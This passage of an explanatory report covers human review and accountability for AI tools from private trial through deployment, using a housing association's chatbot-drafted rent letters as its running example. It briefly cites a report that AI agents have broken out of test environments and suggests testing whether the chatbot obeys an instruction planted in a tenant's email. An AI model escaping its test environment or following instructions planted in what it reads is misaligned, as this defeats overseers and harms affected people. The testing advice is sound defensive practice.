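# Human review and accountability for AI systems, from first experiments to deployment

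## What human review and accountability mean, and the stages an AI tool passes through

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does, and can correct or stop it. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An organisation can have either without the other, although organisations often point to the reviewer when asked who is accountable for an AI system.

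Suppose an employee of a housing association has to write to a tenant who is behind on her rent. The letter is awkward, so the employee opens a consumer chatbot on her personal account, types in the facts and asks for a polite draft. She changes two lines and sends it. A colleague asks how she finished so fast and copies her prompt. A few months later, the whole team drafts its letters this way, new staff learn the prompt in their first week, and the time saved lets each employee handle more tenants. No manager has approved or forbidden the tool. Then a letter goes out with the wrong amount in it, and the tenant wants to know who decided that she owes it.

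### From private trial to continued operation

An organisation that adopts an AI tool deliberately can take it through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | How it would look for the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Private trial | A person tests a consumer chatbot or agent without the organisation's approval | One employee drafts one letter on her own account |
| Approved test | The organisation agrees to a test and sets its limits, usually with old or invented cases | Staff run last year's letters through the tool, with the names removed |
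| Silent trial | The tool runs on real cases, and someone records its outputs without showing them to those who decide | Officers write their own letters for a month while an analyst compares them with the tool's drafts |
| Pilot | Live use, limited in scale and time, informs a decision on wider use | Two officers send AI-drafted letters for eight weeks |
| Deployment | The tool is in regular use, with effects on real people or records | The whole team drafts its letters with it |
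| Continued operation | The tool stays in use while the model, the staff and the work change | The supplier replaces the model, and a new officer inherits the prompt |

The team in the example went from the first row to the fifth, skipping the rows between. It still deployed an AI system, because regular use that affects real people counts as deployment even if nobody decided on it. The team's habit is usually called shadow AI, which means the use at work of AI tools that the employer has not approved or cannot see. A pilot can look much the same from day to day, but it has an end date, when someone has to decide whether to keep using the tool.

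The last row is easy to forget because nothing seems to happen in it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises organisations to watch a system most closely when a new version of its data or model arrives. A team using consumer accounts may not notice when this happens.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

What a reviewer has to do differs from stage to stage, but three phrases describe the basic positions that a person can hold.

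A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve or correct an AI output before it takes effect. In AESIA's hypothetical example of an insulin pump, the system proposes the next dose, and the patient fills the pump only after the doctor has confirmed or adjusted the dose against the patient's blood readings. The employee who edited her first letter before she sent it was also in the loop.

A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials. An AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and flags the ones it cannot handle, such as a report where the seriousness or the cause is in doubt, for a person to resolve. Sources disagree about when the person steps in. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes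 a person who watches in real time, while AESIA describes one who comes in afterwards and can reverse what the system did. The difference matters a lot when the system sends letters, because a letter can't be taken back once it is sent. AESIA advises against on-the-loop oversight in high-risk uses because the harm may be hard to undo.

A human is *in command* when they decide whether, when and how to use the system. A housing director who allows AI drafts for appointment letters, bars them for eviction notices and can withdraw the tool is in command of it, even if she never sees a draft. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the term mainly to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 defined it as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The European Economic and Social Committee,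 an EU advisory body, had called for the same thing in a 2017 opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's press notice on that opinion, rapporteur Catelijne Muller wanted people in command of "if, when and how" AI enters daily life.

These positions can overlap: AESIA treats human command as a layer that always applies, with one of the other two beneath it. Writers also use the terms loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of human command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a trial, but by the definitions above, that researcher is in the loop. A policy that promises "human oversight" is therefore vague unless it also specifies what the person may do, to which outputs, and whether they may do it before or after those outputs take effect.

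### Three origins

The phrase "human in the loop" is loose partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

The oldest belongs to aviation and industrial automation, where an operator handles or watches a machine and takes over when it fails. Anderson and Fort searched old technical documents for the phrase and found its first distinct appearance in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Its early users were engineers who wanted missile fire-control systems to be precise and stable, so the phrase was connected with weapons from the start. They thought of the human as a component of the system. Birmingham and Taylor, writing in 1954, held that a control system performs best when the person in it has to do nothing more complex than "a simple amplifier" does.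 They also observed that people adapt, so a designer can count on the operator to get the most out of a bad system. Some writers of the period gave the human a second role, monitoring the system for safety, and Anderson and Fort see an unresolved tension between the two roles.

Weapons control added the idea of permission. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US military classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by the technology's sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop. A supervised weapon has a human on the loop, who can monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated has the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) classed the armed drones of its day as human-in-the-loop weapons because they needed a human command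 to select a target and fire. US policy does not require such a command, though many people assume it does, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The US Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what level is appropriate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

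In machine learning, the phrase has had a more modest meaning since the early 1990s. It refers to people who help train an algorithm, for instance by labelling data. Someone who marks which of a thousand scanned letters are complaints is in the loop in this sense. Nobody expects her to prevent harm from any particular output, and she may never learn what the finished system does.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent now fills all three roles. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email or databases. The user is supposed to catch harmful mistakes and approve consequential actions, and the developer may use her clicks to train the next model. In all three traditions, the phrase describes her position relative to the machine but doesn't specify which other people she must explain herself to, which is what accountability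 concerns.

### What accountability requires

The definition of accountability at the head of this section comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about European Union institutions and wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

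Scholars have disagreed about the last condition. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who also require that sanctions be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", since an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Consequences may be fines, dismissal or just bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

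This definition excludes transparency and control, which organisations often present as accountability. If the housing association publishes its AI policy on its website, it is being transparent, but this does not by itself give any particular forum the task of scrutiny. If it forbids staff to use chatbots, it is exercising control, because the rule directs their conduct but does not make anyone explain it afterwards.

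Guidance on AI tends to use "accountability" more broadly. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* divides it into answerability (who must justify an outcome) and auditability (the records that make justification possible). It also distinguishes "anticipatory" accountability, before a system goes live, from "remedial" accountability afterwards, and puts the anticipatory kind first. Bovens would count much of this as preparation, because for him accountability concerns past conduct. The two positions are closer than they sound, because he accepts that people behave differently when they expect to face questions later, and a forum can question someone about a trial only if it can find out who ran it.

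Finding that person can be hard because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The team's prompt is one such fatherless tradition. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed.

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the search for individuals.
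- It can go to the top, and leave the director to question her own staff.
- It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to defend morally except in small, collegiate bodies.
- It can judge each individual by what he or she actually contributed. He finds this the fairest, though it depends on someone being able to reconstruct those contributions.

### Responsibility, liability and blame

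Accountability should be distinguished from three related ideas that people confuse with it in ordinary speech. Bovens observes that French, German, Dutch and several other languages do not distinguish "responsibility" from "accountability".

*Responsibility for a task* means that a piece of work is someone's job. *Legal liability* means that the law can make a party pay compensation or bear a penalty. *Blame* is the judgement that someone did wrong, which people can make without any procedure. With the wrong letter, each of these may fall on a different party. The employee was responsible for drafting it, the association may be liable to the tenant, the head of housing may have to account for it to the board, and the team may blame the new officer who pressed send. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning from medical ethics that a human in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", a person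 who absorbs the blame for a failure that began in an opaque system.

A reviewer can be in the loop without being accountable. Suppose the association now pays a temporary worker to approve each AI-drafted letter. She can reject a draft, but she cannot change the prompt, slow the flow of letters or stop the use of the tool, and no one will ask her to justify an approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not add a duty to explain to anyone how they use these powers and skills.

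*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide. It cites the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The briefing also states that adding a human to a process should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

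Likewise, an accountable person need not review any output. A minister answers to parliament for letters she has never read. Parliament must be able to question her, and she must have the power to change things. A *named owner* is the identified person who answers for one use of AI and can change or stop it. The head of housing could own the letter tool and have other people review every draft.

### The people around one letter

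Six parties are involved in the letter to the tenant. The model provider supplies the chatbot, and the housing association is the deploying organisation. Under EU law, a *provider* supplies an AI system under its own name, and a *deployer* uses one under its own authority. Whether an employee's use of an unapproved account makes her employer a deployer is a separate legal question. The manager sets the workload and can permit or forbid the tool. The user writes the prompt, and the reviewer checks the draft. The tenant is the person affected, and she may not know that software was involved in the letter.

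In AESIA's guidance, the deployer decides how much autonomy a system gets, and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. This division does not hold when an employee uses a consumer account, because she makes the choice alone and her employer has negotiated nothing with the provider. She is also both user and reviewer, so the only person checking a draft is the one who gains most from getting it quickly. Mitchell and colleagues find that the user is also the reviewer in commercial products generally, since chatbot companies tell users to check the answers and agents stop to ask users for approval as they work.

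### Three views and four questions

People who have thought about cases like this one come to three different conclusions.

1. An organisation should name the people who answer for a use of AI before the first trial begins, a position close to the Turing Institute's preference for anticipatory accountability.
2. People should experiment first, and the organisation should add rules once it has learned what the tool is good for and where it fails.
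3. Organisations should stop relying on human review to carry accountability, because, in the words of Green (2022), whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions".

Green would rely less on individual overseers and more on institutions. Mitchell and colleagues share his doubts about how organisations now practise human review, but they want developers and deployers to fix it through better interfaces, training and staff rotation.

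The views differ on four questions, all at least partly open to evidence. One is whether private use turns into organisational use. If it seldom does, little is lost by waiting. Another is what happens when trials run without clear accountability, because the second view holds only if the damage is small or at least reversible. A third is how well reviewers catch errors, and the third view depends largely on the answer. The last is who is held accountable in practice when AI-assisted work goes wrong, regardless of the policy set beforehand.

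## The case for naming who is accountable before the first trial

The case for naming an owner early begins with a problem that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the air pollution. Later generations could measure the pollution, but by then the car was very hard to change.

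A technology gets harder to change because other things come to depend on it and people acquire an interest in keeping it. The housing officer who drafted the first letter with a chatbot could have closed her browser and written it herself. A few months later, the team sets caseloads and trains new staff on the assumption that they will use the chatbot.

The dilemma often holds, but not always. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well. New machines often emit pollutants whose effects scientists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers built precaution into the equipment and the daily routines. The article finds risks harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which describes a general-purpose chatbot well.

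### Early rules and the power to stop

The dilemma seems to support experimenting first. If nobody can predict the harm, rules written before the trial will probably address the wrong risk. The housing association might ban tenants' names from prompts but forget to require a check on the amounts owed. This is a good reason to keep early rules few, and even to exempt pilots from some of them.

Deciding who may stop the trial, however, doesn't require a forecast. The association can give the head of housing the power to halt the letters without knowing whether they will go wrong through a false amount, a leaked address or a cruel phrase. She can use it just as well against a harm that nobody has thought of. She should have this power before the trial begins, because trials can do damage too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,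 reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they undo it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling infer that decision-makers should keep more than one option available. When they can't tell how much a remedy would cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less by abandoning them. For the letters, this could mean paying for the tool by the month and keeping the old templates in use for some tenants, so that officers don't forget how to write letters without the tool.

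Genus and Stirling also read Collingridge as wanting people to answer for qualities of the process that anyone can inspect now, such as its openness and reversibility, rather than for outcomes that nobody can foresee. This view of accountability fits the early stages of a trial because an owner can explain from the first day how she would learn of a mistake and how quickly she could withdraw the tool, even if she has no idea what the mistake will be.

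Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. That requires an estimate of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge said was unavailable. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air quality. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted.

This objection is strong against an elaborate system of monitoring but much weaker against naming an owner, which takes little effort. Croy himself thinks most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge. For example, people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. An organisation trying a chatbot today is also in between, since chatbots are already known to state false figures confidently. So the dilemma is a reason to name an owner for every trial, and to add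 heavier safeguards where a rough estimate suggests that the harm could be serious.

### Many hands

The dilemma concerns the difficulty of changing a technology, but finding out who is answerable for it also gets harder with time. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson raised the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*: so many officials have a part in each government decision that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Bovens later applied the problem to European institutions. Thompson thought that holding only the person at the top or the whole group responsible distorted the idea of responsibility, and he defended judging individuals.

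Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission helped to cause it, and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, but if it excuses one employee, it excuses every colleague who could have taken her place, and then nobody is responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when it comes from negligence. An executive cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's blunder if she should have known that blunders of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee that particular one.

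These tests would help the tenant's lawyer work out who was responsible in the housing case. The colleague who copied the prompt, the manager who let caseloads grow and the new officer who pressed send all contributed. But Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults, so even a thorough inquiry can leave part of it that no one is responsible for. He proposes designating overseers in advance, who must monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this and disaster follows, "we will know whom to blame", however many people contributed.

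One of Thompson's cases shows why an organisation might struggle to name who is accountable after a failure. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but deliberately avoided blaming individuals because, as one of its co-chairs later explained, a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Naming someone after a disaster amounts to an accusation, so it is easier to name an owner before a trial, when doing so only divides up the work. Thompson had much larger failures in mind than a wrong rent letter, and his overseers look after the structure of a whole organisation, so applying his argument to a single AI tool extends it.

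### Records

If the association starts keeping records only after the tenant complains, some of what it needs will be gone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) notes that auditors can sometimes write missing documents retroactively or require the product team to do so. The team could still describe what it used the chatbot for and who took part. But if nobody saved a draft that the chatbot produced, the team can't recover it by running the prompt again, because the answer may differ and the supplier may have replaced the model. People's reasons are also hard to recover, since an officer who explains her prompt a year later already knows how things turned out.

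The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes between anticipatory and remedial accountability. In its example of anticipatory accountability, a team deciding which features to include in an AI system logs who took part in the decision and why they chose as they did. In its example of remedial accountability, a rejected job applicant wants assurance that the system that filtered the CVs was not biased, and the organisation can offer him more than its word because it kept logs while building the system.

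Medical device manufacturers already work this way. Raji and colleagues describe their design history file, which documents the inputs, reviews, tests and changes at every stage of a device's development. A letter tool doesn't need a file that large. A dated folder with the prompts, a sample of drafts and officers' corrections would answer most of the tenant's questions, if someone is assigned to keep it from the start.

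### Criteria for success

Suppose two officers use the chatbot for an eight-week pilot. A letter now takes them eight minutes instead of twenty, and five of their 300 letters contain a wrong amount. The officers like the tool and call the pilot a success because it saved time, but a colleague calls it a failure because of the five letters. They can't settle the disagreement because nobody counted the wrong amounts in letters officers wrote without the tool. If the association had decided beforehand that the tool must get amounts wrong no more often than its staff do, it would have had to count the staff's errors first.

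Raji and colleagues observe that safety engineers usually define a threshold below which they will tolerate a risk. They would like similar thresholds for ethical harms but admit these are hard to set. They also stress that the choice of measure reflects someone's values. A tool that screens families for child abuse can wrongly flag a safe family or miss a child in danger, and the organisation must state what it cares about before any calculation can determine which error matters more. If it states this only after seeing the results, it can choose the measure on which the tool did well.

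People tend to resolve doubt in their own favour when they benefit from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody knows how large a catch a fishery can sustain, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards, and fleets overfish despite laws meant to restrain them. This evidence is about fisheries rather than chatbots, but a team that has just saved twelve minutes on every letter has a comparable motive. A pilot may still reveal a harm that nobody had considered, and then the owner should change the criteria set in advance. If the original version is on file, she will have to explain the change.

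### Habit and sunk costs

A popular trial can become hard to end before anyone has decided to continue it. Suppose the association sees the time saved, raises each officer's caseload from 80 tenants to 110, and leaves a vacancy unfilled. Stopping the tool would then mean recruiting someone. Genus and Stirling describe a similar trap in energy planning, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners build power stations for the demand they expect, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises. The forecast then looks correct, although the planners helped make it so. Similarly, a manager may cite the high caseloads as proof that the association needs the chatbot.

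A serious objection to this argument is that late control often works. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people who want to regulate pollution tend to lose at first and win later, as the damage grows and remedies get cheaper. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. But the article counts this as a success only if the environment can take the pollution without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The same condition applies to the letters. The association can correct a wrong amount and apologise, but it can't easily give a tenant her home back. The case for fixing an end date and a stopping condition in advance is therefore much stronger for eviction notices than for appointment letters.

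### How organisations put the view into practice

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the most detailed procedure among these sources, a five-stage internal audit for companies that develop AI. They apply it to two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

1. *Scoping.* Auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should satisfy, then assess whom it might affect. They barely touch the system itself. An error by the photo booth means mostly inconvenience or exclusion, while an error by the screening tool could separate a family or cost a child's life.
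2. *Mapping.* They record who worked on the product and what each person contributed, which creates an internal record of individual accountability. They also interview staff and begin to list the ways in which the product could fail.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including descriptions of the model and its training data. For the smile detector, these reveal that nearly 78 per cent of the faces in the data belong to people aged 45 or under.
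4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some groups of people.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the expectations from the scoping stage and agree on remedies with the engineers. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces. It might cancel the child abuse tool.

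The internal audit that Raji and colleagues describe includes much of what the early-accountability view asks for: a list of contributors, a file that lets someone reconstruct key decisions, and expectations set before the results are known. But the audit happens before launch, which may be long after the first experiment. It is also slow by design and assumes a team of auditors that a housing association won't have. Both example products are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't test whether audited products do less harm. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that other industries treat internal audit as only one of several checks.

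Government guidance tends to be less demanding. *Accountability*, Australia's guidance for public agencies, tells them to consider mechanisms that keep the agency or the relevant decision-maker responsible for any government decision involving AI. During design, agencies should consider whether the decision-maker will be able to override the AI. During operation, they should consider what the decision-maker needs to know about the AI's capacities and limitations, and what records to keep of the decision-maker's reasoning. If the use of the system changes, they should consider how to assess and test the changes. The guidance covers the right stages, but "should consider" is weak wording, and an agency could follow it without ever writing down a name.

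The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about roles, though it addresses the companies that supply the models rather than those that use them. The code is optional, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Commitment 8 covers who at a provider manages systemic risk, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities, give the people who hold them adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

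The four responsibilities are risk ownership (managing the risk), risk support and monitoring (helping the owner and keeping watch), risk assurance (separately checking that the arrangements work), and risk oversight (supervising all of this from a senior level). In a small-scale version at a housing association, the head of housing could own the letter tool, the data protection officer could support her, an internal auditor could check on both, and the board could oversee them. Most importantly, the head of housing would not audit herself. The Commission's report concentrates on allocating these roles because it finds that this needs the most clarification, and it provides a checklist. Even with a written requirement to divide up responsibility, people can evidently be unsure who should do what.

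### What a named owner needs

An obvious objection is that a named owner may be only a name on a form. A director could sign forty such forms, never look at the tools again, and take the blame when one fails. The organisation would then have moved the "moral crumple zone" from junior staff to a director without making anything safer.

Thompson's two conditions for an overseer are a good starting point. She must be independent, so that she doesn't act under compulsion, and knowledgeable, so that she doesn't act in ignorance. He admits that these conditions conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it most. The officer who invented the prompt understands the tool better than anyone, but she would be a poor choice to decide whether to keep using it.

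The owner needs the *power* to change the prompt, restrict what the tool does and suspend it without asking permission from whoever benefits from it. Daria Hvizdalova of the company Make, interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, says of AI workflows, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running". The article adds that the owner must be able to alter or suspend the workflow, and it recommends testing how quickly an organisation can withdraw an AI agent's authority. Most of those quoted are company executives, so this is professional opinion and not evidence that named owners prevent harm. The test is still sensible, because if the head of housing orders a halt on Monday and the letters are still going out on Thursday, she does not really have the power to suspend the tool.

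She needs more *information* than the number of letters sent. Complaints, corrections and queries from tenants reveal problems that this count doesn't show. She should know what the tool is for, what it does badly, which cases staff must refer to her, and when the supplier changes the model. She also needs to hear from the officers who use it, and they will be reluctant to report mistakes if she punishes the first person who does.

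*Time* is the easiest of the three to overlook. The EU code requires providers to give the people responsible for risk money, staff, information and computing resources, which implies that a title alone is not enough. Thompson argues that organisations must create new offices instead of adding oversight to the duties of existing staff. That would be excessive for a tool that drafts appointment letters. The head of housing could manage with a few protected hours a month, as long as she isn't also the owner of thirty other tools. An AI agent that can change rent accounts would justify much more.

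Even with all three, she is accountable only if someone will question her. The board could ask her on fixed dates what has gone wrong, what she has changed and why the tool should stay in use. The first date should come before the team reorganises its work around the tool.

None of this helps with a trial that the owner has never heard of, like the first letter drafted on a personal account. An organisation can make each team head accountable by default for any AI tool the team uses, until someone else takes it on. That gives team heads a reason to ask their staff what they are using, although staff may have reasons not to tell them.

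## What human reviewers do at each stage

An owner can answer for a tool only if someone reviews its output and reports the findings to her. The reviewers and what they check for change as the tool moves from a private trial into regular use. The housing officer who proofreads her own draft checks a single letter before it goes out. An auditor can sample a month of letters to learn how often they go wrong, but only after tenants have received them.

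The table applies the six stages to the housing association's letters. Its middle rows are adapted from medicine, where researchers have described silent trials and early pilots in the most detail.

| Stage | Who reviews | What they examine | What they can stop | What they record | What they should show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial | The user | Her own draft | That draft | Usually nothing | Which task she tried, what she typed in, what went wrong |
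| Approved test | A tester | Drafts for old or invented cases, including awkward ones | The test | Each failure and its likely cause | Results on fresh cases that meet criteria set in advance |
| Silent trial | An expert in the work | Drafts for live cases, next to the letters that staff sent | The move to a pilot | Each disagreement, and who was right | Adequate results on live cases, for every group of tenants |
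| Pilot | A reviewer who approves each output | Every draft before it goes out | Any letter, and the pilot itself if faults pass a set limit | Edits, rejections, reasons, time spent | That reviewer and tool together do at least as well as staff alone |
| Deployment | An operational overseer | Flagged letters, error trends, complaints | A letter, a type of letter or the whole tool | Interventions and incidents | That review still works at full volume |
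| Continued operation | An auditor | A random sample of letters already sent | Nothing directly, but she reports to the owner | The sample, the method, the faults | That the tool still meets its criteria, each time the owner renews it |

### The user and the tester

In a private trial, the user is the only reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over herself (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

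The housing officer has the power to stop a bad draft, since she can delete it. She knows the tenant's case well, but she doesn't know what the chatbot tends to get wrong. Her motivation to check is doubtful too, since she opened the chatbot to save time. It would help if she looked up the rent account and wrote down the amount owed before reading the draft, because then she would only have to compare two figures. Otherwise she has to judge whether the draft's figure looks plausible, and a wrong amount usually looks plausible.

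Even a careful user learns little about the tool. If one draft in 20 contains a fault, the chance that ten in a row are clean is about 60 per cent (0.95^10), so an officer who has had ten good letters may honestly report that the chatbot never makes mistakes. She also chose the ten letters herself, so they may not be typical. She can usefully tell her team head what the task was and what kind of information she typed in, and show them any draft she had to correct.

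Unlike a user, a tester wants to find a bad letter. *Stress testing* means giving a system difficult inputs on purpose. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the examples of scans distorted by metal implants and anatomy unlike anything in the training data, and recommends that researchers document such tests before a tool moves past its silent trial. For the letters, the tester could try a tenant with two tenancies, a tenant who has overpaid, and a tenant who agreed a repayment plan last week. She could also paste in a tenant's email that contains an instruction to the chatbot, to see whether the chatbot follows it.

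The reviewer needs the right answer for each case, and finding it can take more work than running the tool. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a system that checks doctors' notes about cancer patients for six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or the heart muscle. Before testing it, a physician and a research coordinator independently labelled small batches of notes and revised their labelling instructions until they agreed well enough on each side effect. An oncologist settled the disputed cases. A housing association could do the same by asking two officers to mark the same 20 old letters. If the officers disagree about what counts as a fault, the association can't yet measure how many faults its chatbot makes.

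Gallifant and colleagues also refined their prompts on one set of 26 notes and tested the system on 263 others. A tester who corrects the prompt after each failure and reruns the same letters will see the results improve, but she won't know whether the prompt would do any better on new letters.

Their comparison with a plain keyword search is worth copying. Searching the same notes for 779 terms detected whether a side effect was present about as well as some of the language models, or better. The search couldn't grade severity or judge the cause, so the AI system was still useful. But the housing association may find that a mail-merge template, which copies the amount straight from the rent account, is more reliable than the chatbot at getting the amount right, which matters most to the tenant.

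### The silent trial

A tool that passes its tests on old cases can still fail on new ones. A silent trial can reveal this before anybody acts on the output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 on the earlier data but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen affected patient higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

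The researchers looked for the reasons and found that the new patients had a different spread of ages, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. If the hospital had gone straight from the test to live use, its doctors would have received useless predictions from a model with an excellent test score. The researchers also learned that patients didn't know how the model would affect their care, and this influenced the design of the final interface.

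Gallifant and colleagues saw a smaller drop. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's findings that are real with the share of real side effects that it finds. Its maximum is again 1. On old notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. They then ran it silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes, and it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later ones also cover judgements of cause and certainty, but the researchers attribute a real decline to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. The system's fees for all 884 notes were about $18.50, so most of the cost of a trial like this is probably the experts' time.

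How an expert judges the outputs depends on whether later events reveal the right answer. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers silently tested a model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them with the actual stays. A letter has no later outcome to check against, so the expert has to compare the chatbot's draft with the one the officer wrote. Where they differ, the officer may be wrong, so the expert also needs the rent account. She should record who was right as well as how often the two disagreed.

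She should look at more than accuracy. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using the silent period to estimate how many alerts a model will produce, because someone will later have to deal with each one. It also recommends checking the results for each subgroup of patients. A chatbot that usually writes clear letters but muddles those to tenants with foreign names would look fine on average. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, adds two checks: how often the information the model needs is missing, and how often the model is used on a kind of patient it was not built for. It also recommends that researchers lock the model first, so that nobody changes it halfway through. An association whose staff use consumer accounts can't do that, because the supplier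 decides when to change the model.

A silent trial needs approval even though it doesn't affect the work. Governance teams at the hospital trusts had to approve an NHS study of software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that approval was easier because no radiologist would see the results. Staff reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its *safety case*, the document in which a hospital argues that a system is safe enough to use. A housing association could ask for a two-page safety case.

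Before the trial begins, the organisation should give the expert permission to tell staff if she sees that the tool has detected something serious they missed. In a hospital, that might be a patient with inflammation of the heart. Telling the doctor would spoil one data point, but if she keeps quiet, the patient could die.

Because people don't see the output during the trial, it can't show how they would behave if they did. The trial also suits some tools better than others. A chatbot's draft can be saved without anyone reading it, but when an AI agent updates rent accounts, each step depends on the effects of the one before. Testing the agent silently therefore requires a copy of the accounts for it to change, and the copy may leave out a complication that would have caused trouble in the real accounts.

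### The pilot

In a pilot, outputs reach the people who use them, and reviewers mainly study those people together with the tool. The best-known guidance for this stage in medicine is DECIDE-AI, published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (2022). It covers small live studies of AI systems that advise clinicians. Under DECIDE-AI, these studies are meant to measure how the system actually performs at small scale, make sure it is safe, examine the human factors in its use, and prepare for larger trials. More than a hundred experts helped choose the guideline's 17 items on AI and ten general ones.

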